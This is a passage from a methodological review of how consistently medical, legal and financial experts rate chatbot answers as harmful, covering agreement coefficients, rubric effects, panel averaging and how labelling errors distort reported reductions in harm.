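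In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer published a far lower estimate of 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. Physicians in their study reviewed 111 deaths at seven hospitals for US veterans, according to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*. They judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but called only 6% probably or definitely preventable. The wording of the question therefore changed the rate almost fourfold for the same records.

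Hayward and Hofer's figure was 6% before they estimated how many of the patients would have lived another three months. A critique published by the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation in 2001 pointed out that this is close to the 8% in the earlier Medical Practice Study. The three-month estimate therefore accounts for some of the difference between the national totals. The critique also suggested that many of the physicians may have wanted, at least unconsciously, to show that things were not as bad as people said. Such a shared bias could have made their ratings wrong even if they agreed perfectly.

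The number of reviewers also matters. Hayward, Heisler and colleagues (2007) reviewed the literature on preventable deaths in US hospitals and found that most estimates relied on one to three physicians per case. They warned that ignoring measurement error in such classifications can badly distort an estimate.

Suppose, for example, that 50 of 1,000 deaths were preventable, and that two physicians, judging independently, each recognise 80% of these but also call 10% of the other deaths preventable. Kappa between them would be about 0.20, close to the value Thomas and colleagues found for negligence.

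| Who decides | Deaths labelled preventable |
|---|---|
| One physician | 135 |
| Majority of three | 71 |
| Majority of five | 55 |
| Majority of nine | 50 |
| All of three | 27 |

A single physician raises 95 false alarms and recognises 40 preventable deaths. Larger panels outvote most of the false alarms, so the estimate of preventable deaths falls as the panel grows. Harmful chatbot answers are also usually a minority, so a count based on one physician per answer can be too high.

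### Recent studies of model answers

The ten physicians in the German study by Philipp and colleagues had a comparatively simple task. Each model answer was a word or short technical term that filled the gap in a flashcard sentence, and the physicians could see the card's own answer. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, pairs of physicians agreed on 84.1% of the labels on average, and the mean kappa was 0.61.

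Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had two psychologists and four counsellors or family therapists rate whole conversations. In each of the 90 simulated conversations, one language model played a person with mental health problems, usually at some risk of suicide, and a general-purpose chatbot replied. Three of the six raters assessed each conversation on five aspects of safety, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the person to human help. They rated each aspect as "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77.

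Agreement was highest in a study of diabetic kidney disease, *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Five clinicians labelled 252 chatbot answers as safe or potentially unsafe. Their Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.85.

Two other groups found much lower agreement on harm. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues (2026) asked five experts to score 50 answers about bone stress injuries (overuse injuries common in runners) on seven qualities. The researchers measured agreement with AC2, a version of Gwet's AC1 for graded scales. It was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.29 for harm, the lowest of the seven.

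*Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) studied impressions, the short summaries at the end of radiology reports. Each of 200 scans of cancer patients had three summaries, one by the original radiologist, one by a model trained on the hospital's reports and one by a general-purpose model. Oncologists and radiologists rated how likely each summary was to harm the patient and how severe the harm would be. Agreement on these ratings, measured by alpha, was between 0.05 and 0.12.

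In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied ethical conflicts, where avoiding harm is only one consideration. They wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two defensible recommendations. Eight physicians marked whether each recommendation promoted, violated or did not affect the patient's autonomy, the patient's best interest, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Pairs of physicians gave the same mark 59.0% of the time.

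| Study | Raters per item | Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 5 | Safe or potentially unsafe | Fleiss' kappa 0.85 |
| Bentley and colleagues | 3 | Four safety categories | Alpha 0.77 |
| Philipp and colleagues | 10 | Correct or incorrect | Mean kappa 0.61 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Effect on four values | Alpha 0.53 |
| Gandini and colleagues | 5 | Harm, on a 5-point scale | AC2 0.29 |
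| Phadke and colleagues | 2 | Harm, on two 3-point scales | Alpha 0.05 to 0.12 |

The order of the rows is only a rough guide to how far the physicians agree, because the coefficients correct for chance in different ways. But the values vary too widely for that to be the only reason.

### Finding a fault and judging how bad it is

Some of the variation in agreement comes from what the physicians had to decide. The German study offers a fairly clean comparison, because the same ten physicians judged both correctness and difficulty for the same 200 questions. Alpha was 0.60 for whether an answer was correct, but 0.21 for whether the question was easy, medium or hard. Physicians can usually check a fact against common knowledge, but they have no common scale for difficulty or for severity of harm. In NOHARM, too, the physicians' high concordance reflected agreement on whether an action was appropriate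 more than agreement on how severe the harm would be.

Gandini and colleagues argue that their figure for harm was low because harm depends on context and on how much risk a clinician will accept, and experts from different professions may weigh these differently. Their panel included surgeons, sports physicians, physiotherapists and radiologists.

The rating scale may also have lowered agreement on harm. The experts scored every quality, including harm, from 1, "very poor", to 5, "excellent". An expert who found an answer harmless was presumably meant to give it a 5, but could easily have taken a high score to mean a lot of harm and given it a 1. If four experts gave every answer a 5 and the fifth gave every answer a 1, AC2 would fall to 0.43, although all five thought the answers harmless. The harm scores did vary widely. For four of the five models, the middle half of the harm scores ran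 from 3 to 5, while most accuracy scores were 4 or 5. Publishing each expert's scores separately would show whether one of them had used the scale backwards.

The suicide study had a detailed rubric, and its disagreements followed a different pattern. All three clinicians chose the same category in 336 of 450 cases. When the clinicians were compared in pairs, they disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons. The most common disagreement, with 63 of the 229, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", although one would expect most disagreements on a graded scale to be between neighbouring categories. Only 51 were between "best practice" and the middle category.

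The rubric probably produced many of these extreme splits. The most serious fault determines the rating, however good the rest of the conversation is. When a person may be at risk, a chatbot that asks one clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts or safety meets the standard for "best practice", and one that fails to clarify the risk has "high potential for harm". The middle category is for repeated or unnecessary questions. Two clinicians who differ slightly over whether a question was clear enough will therefore give ratings at opposite ends of the scale. Bentley and colleagues accept that the definitions need more work, particularly those for guiding people to human care, where clinicians disagreed 34% of the time.

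The figure of 0.77 may also slightly overstate the raters' agreement, because it pools five aspects of safety with very different typical ratings. Clinicians almost never faulted a chatbot for missing signs of risk (4 of 270 ratings), but they often faulted it for failing to ask about them (144 of 270). Some of the agreement beyond chance therefore comes from knowing which aspect is being rated. Alpha for a single aspect is a stricter test, though 90 conversations are too few to estimate it precisely.

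In 83% of the disagreements between physicians in the study by Chandak and colleagues, one physician thought that a recommendation affected a value and the other marked it as neutral. In the remaining 17%, one chose "promotes" and the other chose "violates". Deciding whether an effect is present is therefore not always easy, and physicians also need a shared sense of how large an effect must be to be worth marking.

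### Rare harms and trained raters

Raters in the radiology study seldom saw any risk of harm, and the average rating for likelihood of harm was between 1.01 and 1.14 on a scale that starts at 1. When harm is this rare, alpha can be low even if raters usually agree that a summary is harmless, but a low alpha does mean that when one rater flagged possible harm, another rarely flagged the same summary.

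Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because unsafe answers were also uncommon in the kidney study. A majority of the five clinicians called only 30 of the 252 answers potentially unsafe. At that prevalence, a kappa of 0.85 implies that about 97% of pairs of labels matched and that the clinicians mostly flagged the same answers.

Yu and colleagues also helped their clinicians by using clinical guidelines to specify in advance what a good answer to each question must contain and which errors and omissions would matter. The clinicians attended a 90-minute training session, scored 30 practice answers and discussed those they had scored differently. Bentley and colleagues also trained their raters, and gave them general feedback after each set of 30 conversations. Phadke and colleagues deliberately provided no training or feedback, because they wanted to capture clinicians' ordinary views and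 feared that instruction would bias them.

Both approaches are defensible, but agreement after training mainly shows that clinicians can learn a standard. Anyone who wants to know how physicians in general would judge a chatbot also needs to know how far they agree without training. The five clinicians scored the 30 practice answers independently before discussing them, so those scores could have provided a rough estimate, but Yu and colleagues left the practice answers out of their analysis.

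The timing of discussion between raters can also affect how far they appear to agree. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), three emergency physicians rated notes used to transfer patients from the emergency department to a hospital ward. They practised on ten cases, scored 50 patients' notes independently, and then met again to make sure they interpreted the scales the same way. The ICC was 0.79 for completeness, 0.70 for curation (how well a note selects what matters) and 0.59 for readability. If the physicians changed any scores at that second meeting, these figures overstate their independent agreement. The figures also come from a version of the ICC that ignores a rater's consistent harshness, unlike the one Yu and colleagues used.

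Hartman and colleagues and Phadke and colleagues both included texts written by physicians among those to be rated, a useful precaution when raters are unreliable. The comparison shows how often the same raters find danger in ordinary professional work, so that false alarms are not all counted against the model. The physician-written handoff notes averaged 4.50 out of 5 for safety, compared with 4.06 for the model's notes. In the radiology study, raters did not know which summaries were human-written, and they gave those summaries harm ratings about as low as the models' summaries.

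### The rater's specialty and the missing patient

A physician's specialty affects how harmful a summary seems. In the radiology study, the general-purpose model's summaries averaged 75 words, against 41 for the original radiologists' summaries. Radiologists found the model's summaries much less concise and strongly preferred the original radiologists'. Oncologists had no clear preference, and they rated the possible extent of harm slightly lower for the model's summaries (1.05) than for the original radiologists' (1.17). Independent radiologists rated the two about the same (1.14 for the model's and 1.12 for the original radiologists'). An oncologist who plans treatment from the summary may worry more about a missing finding than about extra length.

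Phadke and colleagues doubt that a gap this small matters clinically, and with only three oncologists, the gap could reflect the habits of one or two people. But a study that recruited only radiologists would have missed it.

Raters may also have to judge answers outside their field. Eight of the ten physicians in the German study worked in neurology departments, but the flashcards prepare students for a general medical examination. Philipp and colleagues let physicians abstain, and the typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. The kappa calculation excludes abstentions, so the mean of 0.61 covers only answers that both physicians felt able to judge. Forcing them to label the rest would probably have lowered it.

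Raters often know almost nothing about the patient, and if they have to imagine one, they may imagine different people. In the kidney study, one chatbot's answer gave daily fluid limits for each stage of the disease, some as low as 600 to 800 millilitres, but included no questions about urine output, swelling, heart failure or dialysis. Such a limit can be sensible for someone on dialysis who passes little urine but harmful for someone else. Yu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by treating advice that ignored the patient's circumstances as a fault in itself. Six of the 30 unsafe answers were rated unsafe because their advice on fluids was not individualised enough.

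Raters who see a whole conversation have more context, but they can still interpret it differently. Bentley and colleagues wrote each simulated person to have a particular level of suicide risk. The clinicians' estimates matched that level in 71.6% of ratings, and when they differed, the clinician nearly always saw less risk. These estimates can affect the harm label because, when the danger is immediate, the rubric sets extra requirements for the chatbot, such as urging the person not to stay alone. A clinician who sees less risk may therefore excuse an omission that a colleague marks as harmful.

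More information would not settle every disagreement, because well-informed physicians can rank a patient's safety and a patient's wishes differently. Chandak and colleagues also asked 25 physicians to choose between the two recommendations in each of their 50 dilemmas. All of them read the same description, which included the wishes of the patient or the patient's representative. Fleiss' kappa was 0.24, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither recommendation received more than 70% of the votes. The dilemmas were built to be hard, and physicians had rejected 60 of 110 candidates, so these results are weak evidence of how often physicians disagree in ordinary practice.

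Phadke and colleagues likewise attribute their low agreement mainly to legitimate differences in judgement, and question whether a summary has a single correct rating. This may be right for conciseness or usefulness, but it is harder to accept for correctness, where alpha among the independent radiologists was 0.03. Random carelessness would produce the same number. Asking the same physicians to rate the same summaries again some months later would help to separate the two explanations, because physicians with firm but different standards would repeat their earlier ratings and careless ones would not.

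### What averaging can do

When individual raters are unreliable, researchers can combine several of them. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a real difference between answers and an error that belongs to the rater alone. Averaging the ratings of *k* people leaves the real differences as they were and divides the variance of the error by *k*. Putting the smaller error into the formula for the ICC gives the Spearman-Brown formula, named after Charles Spearman and William Brown:

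rₖ = k·r₁ / (1 + (k − 1)·r₁)

Here r₁ is the reliability of one rater and rₖ is the reliability of the average of *k* raters. In the kidney study, the ICC for one clinician's ratings of accuracy was 0.647. With five clinicians the formula gives (5 × 0.647) / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588, or 0.90, which matches the 0.902 that Yu and colleagues report for the average of the five. For ratings of empathy, averaging raised the ICC from 0.552 to 0.860.

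The higher figure applies only to the average of the five clinicians' ratings. If one of them rated new answers alone, the reliability of those ratings would be about 0.65.

The next table applies the formula to some of the other studies, using kappa and alpha as rough substitutes for the reliability of one rater, and the share of raters who see harm as the average rating.

| Reliability of one rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters | Raters needed for 0.90 |
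|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (harm in radiology summaries) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 81 |
| 0.20 (negligent adverse events) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 36 |
| 0.40 (adverse events) | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 14 |
| 0.647 (accuracy of kidney answers) | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 |

Averaging works well when individual raters are fairly reliable. The radiology harm ratings were so unreliable that no realistic panel would be large enough to produce a reliable average, and the money would be better spent on a clearer rubric or a sample with a higher share of dangerous summaries.

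The German study also shows the benefit of a panel. Pairs of physicians had a mean kappa of 0.61. When Philipp and colleagues compared each physician with the majority of the other nine, the mean rose to 0.71, because a majority of nine contains fewer personal errors than any one colleague's judgement.

### Errors that raters share

The formula assumes that raters err independently. If all five clinicians make the same mistake about an answer, averaging their ratings does not reduce the error.

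The ICC cannot detect such mistakes, because it treats all variation that the raters share as real differences between the answers. In the kidney figures, if the total variance of one clinician's accuracy ratings is 1, the clinician's own errors account for 0.353 and the other 0.647 is common to all five clinicians. Suppose that 0.500 of this shared variance reflects the answers' real accuracy and 0.147 comes from shared mistakes. The ICC would still be 0.647 for one clinician and 0.902 for five, but only about 70% of the variance in the five-person average would reflect real accuracy, since 0.500 / (0.500 + 0.147 + 0.353/5) is 0.70. Even with an unlimited number of clinicians, that share would rise only to about 77%.

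In several of these studies, the raters could plausibly have made the same mistakes for the same reason. All ten German physicians saw the flashcard's answer, so a wrong card could have misled them all. The five kidney specialists used the same guidelines and had settled their differences in the same practice session, so an error in either would have affected all of them. The six clinicians in the suicide study all worked for one company, Spring Health, and may have picked up similar ideas of good practice there.

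Researchers could find some of these errors by recruiting a second panel from other institutions and giving it neither the reference answers nor the training. That panel would still miss a mistake common to the whole profession. Finding such a mistake would require tracking outcomes in patients who followed the advice, which none of these studies of model answers did.

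## Lawyers and financial professionals rating model answers

Much less evidence exists for law and finance than for medicine. In several studies, physicians labelled model answers as safe or unsafe, and the researchers published how closely the physicians agreed. No comparable figure appears to exist for how closely lawyers or financial advisers agree that an answer would harm a client. Lawyers have mostly judged whether answers are correct and properly sourced, and financial professionals have mostly judged whether answers break a rule or meet a list of criteria, so these labels measure harm only indirectly.

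### Coding the answers of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial legal research tools (Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and GPT-4, a general-purpose model. The legal tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes an answer with citations. Magesh and colleagues publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, so that nobody could suspect them of choosing questions that made the tools look bad.

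Raters first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then checked the sources of correct answers. A single false statement made an answer incorrect. A correct answer was "grounded" if its key statements cited legal documents that supported them, "ungrounded" if they cited nothing, and "misgrounded" if the source did not support the claim or did not apply. For example, the statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage is grounded if it cites Obergefell v. Hodges, which established the right in 2015, but misgrounded if it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a 1966 case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded, accurate if it is correct and grounded, and incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded.

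By this definition, about 17% of the answers from Lexis+ AI and from Ask Practical Law AI were hallucinated, as were 33% of Westlaw's. The products date from spring 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the figures with caution now. The coding rules will stay relevant longer, because they affect how many answers are counted as hallucinated.

One false statement is enough for an answer to count as hallucinated, so long answers are at a disadvantage. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If every word carried the same risk of error, 350-word answers from Lexis+ AI would contain a hallucination about 26% of the time. On this rough calculation, length alone could explain about half of the gap between the two tools. The rule is defensible because a lawyer who relies on a long answer relies on all of it, but the gap is weaker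 evidence about accuracy per statement than it seems.

The coding rules are much more lenient about omissions. An answer with correct information counted as correct even if it did not fully address the question. If a tool gave the right filing deadline but left out an exception that applied to the client, the answer would not count as hallucinated, though the client might lose the case. These rules would miss many omissions of the kind that made up most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

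Three raters with legal expertise divided the answers among themselves, so that one person coded each answer. A fourth rater coded a random sample of 48 without seeing the earlier labels or talking to the other three, and knew the method only from the written instructions. This is a stricter test than measuring agreement between raters who trained together, as some of the medical studies did. The fourth rater chose the same final label for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), and kappa was 0.77. Because the sample was small, the true level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

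### Why a citation is easier to check than a harm

When two lawyers disagree about a citation in a chatbot's answer, one can usually settle the matter by showing the other the relevant passage. For example, a chatbot might tell a tenant without heating that she may stop paying rent, and cite a court decision. Both lawyers would open the same document to check whether the decision exists, whether it concerns rent withheld over repairs, and whether a later court has overruled it.

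If a model advises a tenant to withhold rent until her landlord fixes the boiler, lawyers judging whether the advice would hurt her have to predict things that no document contains. These include whether she will give the landlord written notice and set the unpaid rent aside, whether the landlord will sue or fix the boiler, and whether the local judge will be strict or forgiving. A lawyer who has seen tenants evicted for withholding rent may call the answer dangerous, while one who is used to landlords settling may not, and neither can show that the other has misread anything.

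In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two authors rated a model's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They agreed with a kappa of 0.88, and they note that the task did not require specialised legal expertise. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), legal experts rated answers as a whole and then point by point. Rating point by point raised agreement on correctness by 11%, but agreement on relevance stayed low.

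Those studies differ in raters and materials, so a comparison within one panel is more convincing. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade written legal answers, describes a study in which three examiners graded 15 essay answers for the Thai bar exam. Agreement (alpha) among the examiners was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit.

Checking a citation takes some legal judgement. Magesh and colleagues describe a Lexis+ AI answer that gave a rule about searching cars and cited People v. Lopez in support. Lopez is a real case that discusses the rule, but the court in that case overturned it. A rater who only confirmed that the case existed would have passed the answer.

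### Lawyers grading advice

Cheong and colleagues (2024) asked legal experts when chatbots should give legal advice. According to *Objection Overruled!* (2024), their guidance was that models should keep to "non-opinion facts", such as what a particular law provides, and not advise people on their own circumstances. If developers followed that guidance, raters would only have to decide whether an answer contained advice, not whether the advice was good.

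*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) covers 23 chatbots dating from 2023 onwards, and finds that companies have reconfigured popular models to refuse less and help more. Attorneys who reviewed a sample of the conversations found poor and at times dangerous advice. The chatbots repeatedly failed to ask for relevant facts. The consequences of following the advice could have included deportation, the loss of a home and separation from family. This review is the closest legal counterpart to the physicians' harm ratings.

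Most other recent studies asked people with legal training to judge quality. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a 413-question test from the company Vals AI, attorneys wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each question. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, and one invalid link to a source makes the whole answer wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that uses the test, explains that the grading is strict because a partly correct legal answer can read as sound while omitting a critical point. The incomplete answer about the filing deadline, which Magesh and colleagues would code as correct, would fail this test if the exception were among the criteria.

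In *JudgmentBench* (2026), practising attorneys graded answers to 30 tasks, some by scoring them against a rubric and some by choosing the better of two. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), three people with formal legal training compared 500 pairs of model-written arguments without knowing which model wrote each one. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), law graduates, law students and qualified lawyers judged whether excerpts of technical documentation complied with the European Union's AI Act.

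| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 1 per answer, another for 48 | Accurate, incomplete or hallucinated | Kappa 0.77 |
| *AIReg-Bench* | 3 per excerpt | Compliance with a regulation | Alpha 0.65 |
| *Legal Research Bench* | 3, on 341 criteria | Whether an answer meets a criterion | Kappa 0.64 |
| *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* | 3 per pair | Which argument is better | Alpha 0.62 |
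| *JudgmentBench* | Practising attorneys | Quality, scored against a rubric | 0.44 |

Raters who agree fairly well on single criteria can still agree poorly on whole answers. Questions in *Legal Research Bench* have a little over nine required criteria on average. If two attorneys each wrongly fail a criterion 3% of the time, each will pass an answer that meets all nine criteria only 76% of the time (0.97 to the ninth power), and they will reach the same verdict on it 64% of the time.

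Choosing between two answers seems to be easier than scoring one. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers instructed a model to write versions of each answer at different levels of quality. According to Nagl, attorneys' choices between pairs of versions had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. Real answers would probably be harder to rank, because their quality isn't varied deliberately. Comparisons also can't yield a harm rate, because an attorney can be sure that one answer is better than another even when both would lose the client's case.

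Percent agreement can also make comparisons look more reliable than they are. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, at least two of the three raters chose the same label for 96% of the pairs. But there were only three labels (either argument, or a tie), so at least two of three people choosing at random would agree 78% of the time.

Some legal studies report far higher coefficients. In *LP-Eval* (2026), a final-year law student and a researcher with a doctorate in law rated model-written statements of law, and Gwet's AC1 was 0.96. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two raters scored a model's summaries of court judgments, and the related AC2 never fell below 0.93. Most ratings in both studies were high, so the figures are weak evidence of whether the raters would have agreed on harmful material.

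Lawyers also disagreed when grading written answers long before chatbots existed. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, and that of the average of all 17 was 0.96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. For a mock exam in Germany, 15 or 16 graders marked each script with a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 18.

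### Rule-breaking in financial answers

The main financial study is *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025), from the financial data company Bloomberg. It defines 14 categories of risky content, based on the rules that govern investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers. The categories include disclosure of confidential information, market abuse and other misconduct, and "financial services impartiality". Impartiality covers any suggestion about whether to buy, sell or hold an investment, so it applies to a question such as whether to buy a particular fund today.

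Under this scheme, a label of "unsafe" often means that a system did something outside its permitted role. Advising someone to buy a fund would be a violation however good the advice was. This makes sense for a company that wants to offer information without acting as an adviser, but the label can't be used to count investors who would lose money.

The data came from four red-teaming events, where participants tried to make question-answering systems misbehave. They had backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance, and were trained on the categories. They produced 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs. At least three trained raters labelled most of the examples, and the majority label became final. Two subject-matter experts labelled the other 2,337 using the list of categories, without detailed instructions. Gehrmann and colleagues also refined the instructions during the work, and judged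 the results consistent enough to combine. The paper's main text gives no agreement figure. Having both groups label some of the same examples would have helped show how much the detailed instructions changed the labels.

Raters found 772 outputs unsafe, about 10.5%. Because the participants were trying to cause trouble, this rate does not apply to ordinary use. About half of the unsafe outputs (394) were in the category for attempts to trick a system into ignoring its instructions. Gehrmann and colleagues acknowledge that this category describes a method and not an outcome, so the label does not by itself indicate harm to anyone.

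Gehrmann and colleagues used the labels to test four general-purpose safety filters, which proved a poor fit for finance. In their default settings, the filters caught only 7% to 22% of the unsafe inputs.

### Criteria for finance and law in PRBench

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), at the data company Scale AI, came closer to labelling harm in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 600 tasks in finance and 500 in law. The lawyers held a law degree, and the financial professionals had a master's degree, the CFA qualification for investment analysts or at least six years of experience. For each task, the professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria and weighted each one from −10 to +10. The lowest weights, from −8 to −10, are for "critically detrimental" errors, which make an answer invalid, harmful or unethical.

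The overall score hides these errors because it adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the total positive weight. If the positive weights for a task total 60, an answer that earns 55 points but makes one harmful error at −10 scores 0.75, while a harmless answer that earns 40 points scores 0.67. Anyone who wants a harm rate from PRBench has to count the critically detrimental errors separately.

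Other experts then reviewed each finished criterion and agreed 93.9% of the time. Like the bankers who checked ExpGuard's labels, they were responding to an existing judgement, which makes agreement easier. Tasks have between 17 and 18 criteria on average, so at this rate an independent expert would still reject about one criterion per task.

Experts had more trouble applying the criteria than accepting them. Two experts marked which criteria were met by two models' answers to 101 tasks, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.589. Akyürek and colleagues had required each criterion to be objective and test only one thing, so vague wording is unlikely to explain all of the disagreement.

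No study from 2026 appears to have had analysts or advisers rate how much harm a model's financial answers would do. The financial labels in Trident-Bench and ExpGuard's test set concern professional codes and legality rather than the amount of harm.

### Rules that depend on place and date

A legal answer can be right in one state and seriously harmful in another. For example, a chatbot advising a tenant might cite a valid decision from a state that allows tenants to withhold rent when her own state does not. Medical guidelines also differ between countries, but a drug that damages the kidneys does so everywhere. Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to indicate the jurisdiction in their questions, partly to make grading less subjective. The tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies, so a rater qualified in one legal system lacks the expertise to grade many of them.

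Whether a legal answer is correct can depend on the date as well as the jurisdiction. In tests by Magesh and colleagues, one answer from Lexis+ AI stated that courts assess abortion restrictions by the "undue burden" standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey. The raters coded this as a hallucination because the Supreme Court had overruled Casey in 2022, but the same answer would have been correct a year before that ruling. Of the 202 questions, 70 depended on a jurisdiction or a date. Labels that were correct when assigned can therefore become wrong when the law changes, and researchers who reuse an old test set may count good answers as harmful.

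In finance, the standard also depends on who is giving the advice. Gehrmann and colleagues explain that in the United States, an investment adviser may owe a client a fiduciary duty, which means putting the client's interests first at all times. A broker must act in the best interest of an ordinary investor but is not a full fiduciary, and a looser suitability standard applies to institutions. A rater judging whether a chatbot's recommendation was improper has to decide which of these roles the chatbot was playing. Gehrmann and colleagues deliberately left this open, and included categories for risks specific to a jurisdiction or a product, which each firm has to define for itself.

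### Gains and losses as evidence

Whether a client gained or lost money does not show whether the financial advice was good. Suppose a sensible mixed fund returns 5% a year on average with a standard deviation of 15%, and a single risky share returns 8% with a standard deviation of 40%. If returns follow a normal distribution, the fund will lose money in about 37% of years and the share in about 42%.

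If the client is a retired person who can't afford a large loss, the fund is suitable and the share is not. A rater who called advice harmful whenever the client lost money within a year would then have a sensitivity of 42% and a specificity of 63%, which is little better than chance. The share is unsuitable because of the size of the possible loss. In the worst year out of 20, it loses about 58% or more, compared with about 20% or more for the fund.

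Raters of financial advice who know how prices later moved may find it hard to ignore that knowledge, so they should see the date of the answer and only the information available at that time. Raters of legal advice should likewise not be told how the case ended, because the outcome of a case doesn't always reflect its merits.

### Two raters who are both right

A user might write, "I have inherited $60,000 and owe $60,000 on my mortgage at 6%. Should I pay it off?" The chatbot might recommend paying off the whole mortgage because this saves about $3,600 a year in interest without any risk.

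One financial planner labels the model's advice to pay off a 6% loan with an inheritance harmless, because the arithmetic is right and few safe investments pay that much. Another labels it harmful because, if the inheritance is the user's only savings, she will have no cash left, and if she then loses her job, a bank is unlikely to lend her the money back. The planners agree about interest rates and the danger of having no cash, but they have imagined different clients, both of whom fit the question.

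The planners would agree if they labelled the answer separately for two described clients. Both would call it harmless for someone with a secure job and another $30,000 in the bank, and harmful for someone with no other savings. But they might disagree even with the client described. If the client had $8,000 in the bank, enough for about two months, one planner might accept the risk while the other insisted on six months' reserve, and there is no rule for deciding which of them is right.

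Nagl explains that under German examination law, an examiner must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued. Raters who have to choose between "harmful" and "harmless" can't follow this principle, so their labels won't distinguish differences of professional opinion from mistakes.

A rubric could make the two planners agree by treating the failure to ask about savings as a fault in itself, as Yu and colleagues did with advice on fluids in the kidney study. Both planners would then flag the answer, but the label would show only that a question was missing, not that they thought this client would be hurt. A majority vote with a third planner would also produce a single label, but it might only reflect which client two of the three had imagined.

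## How labelling errors change a reported reduction

When two raters disagree about an answer, one of them may have made a mistake, and labelling mistakes change the reduction that a study reports. The usual calculation of this effect assumes that every output is truly harmful or truly harmless. That isn't always true, as the two financial planners who were both right about different clients show, but the assumption lets us work out how ordinary mistakes change the reported percentage.

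### Equal errors before and after

Let p be the share of outputs that are truly harmful. A rater with sensitivity Se flags p·Se of all outputs correctly, and a rater with specificity Sp flags (1 − p)(1 − Sp) of them by mistake. The flagged rate q is the sum:

q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp) = (1 − Sp) + p(Se + Sp − 1)

The second form shows that no safeguard can reduce the flagged rate below 1 − Sp, because the rater would still flag that share of outputs even if none were harmful.

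Write p₀ and q₀ for the true and flagged rates before the safeguard and p₁ and q₁ for the rates after it. If the rater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the floor cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other:

q₀ − q₁ = (p₀ − p₁)(Se + Sp − 1)

Dividing both sides by q₀ gives the relative reduction that the study will report:

(q₀ − q₁) / q₀ = [(p₀ − p₁) / p₀] × [p₀(Se + Sp − 1) / q₀]

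The first bracket is the true relative reduction. The second is a shrinkage factor, which is below 1 whenever the rater flags any harmless outputs.

Suppose a rater has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a safeguard halves the true harm rate from 10% to 5%. Among 2,000 outputs collected before the change, the rater flags 160 of the 200 harmful outputs and 90 of the 1,800 harmless ones, for a total of 250. Among 2,000 collected afterwards, the rater flags 80 of the 100 harmful outputs and 95 of the 1,900 harmless ones, for a total of 175. The reported reduction is therefore 30%, although the true reduction is 50%.

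The same rater's labels understate the reduction much more when harm is rare. If the true rate halves from 2% to 1%, the flags fall from 130 to 115, a reduction of about 12%. About 75% of the flags before the change and 86% of those after it are false, and the number of false flags rises by one when the safeguard is added.

Missed harms alone do not shrink the relative reduction. With perfect specificity, the rater in the first example would flag 160 outputs before and 80 after, which gives the correct 50% reduction. The absolute rates would still be too low, since a fall from 10% to 5% would appear as a fall from 8% to 4%.

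The table gives the reported reduction when the true reduction is 50% and sensitivity is 0.80.

| True harm rate before | Sp = 1.00 | Sp = 0.99 | Sp = 0.95 | Sp = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 48% | 41% | 34% |
| 10% | 50% | 44% | 30% | 21% |
| 2% | 50% | 31% | 12% | 6% |

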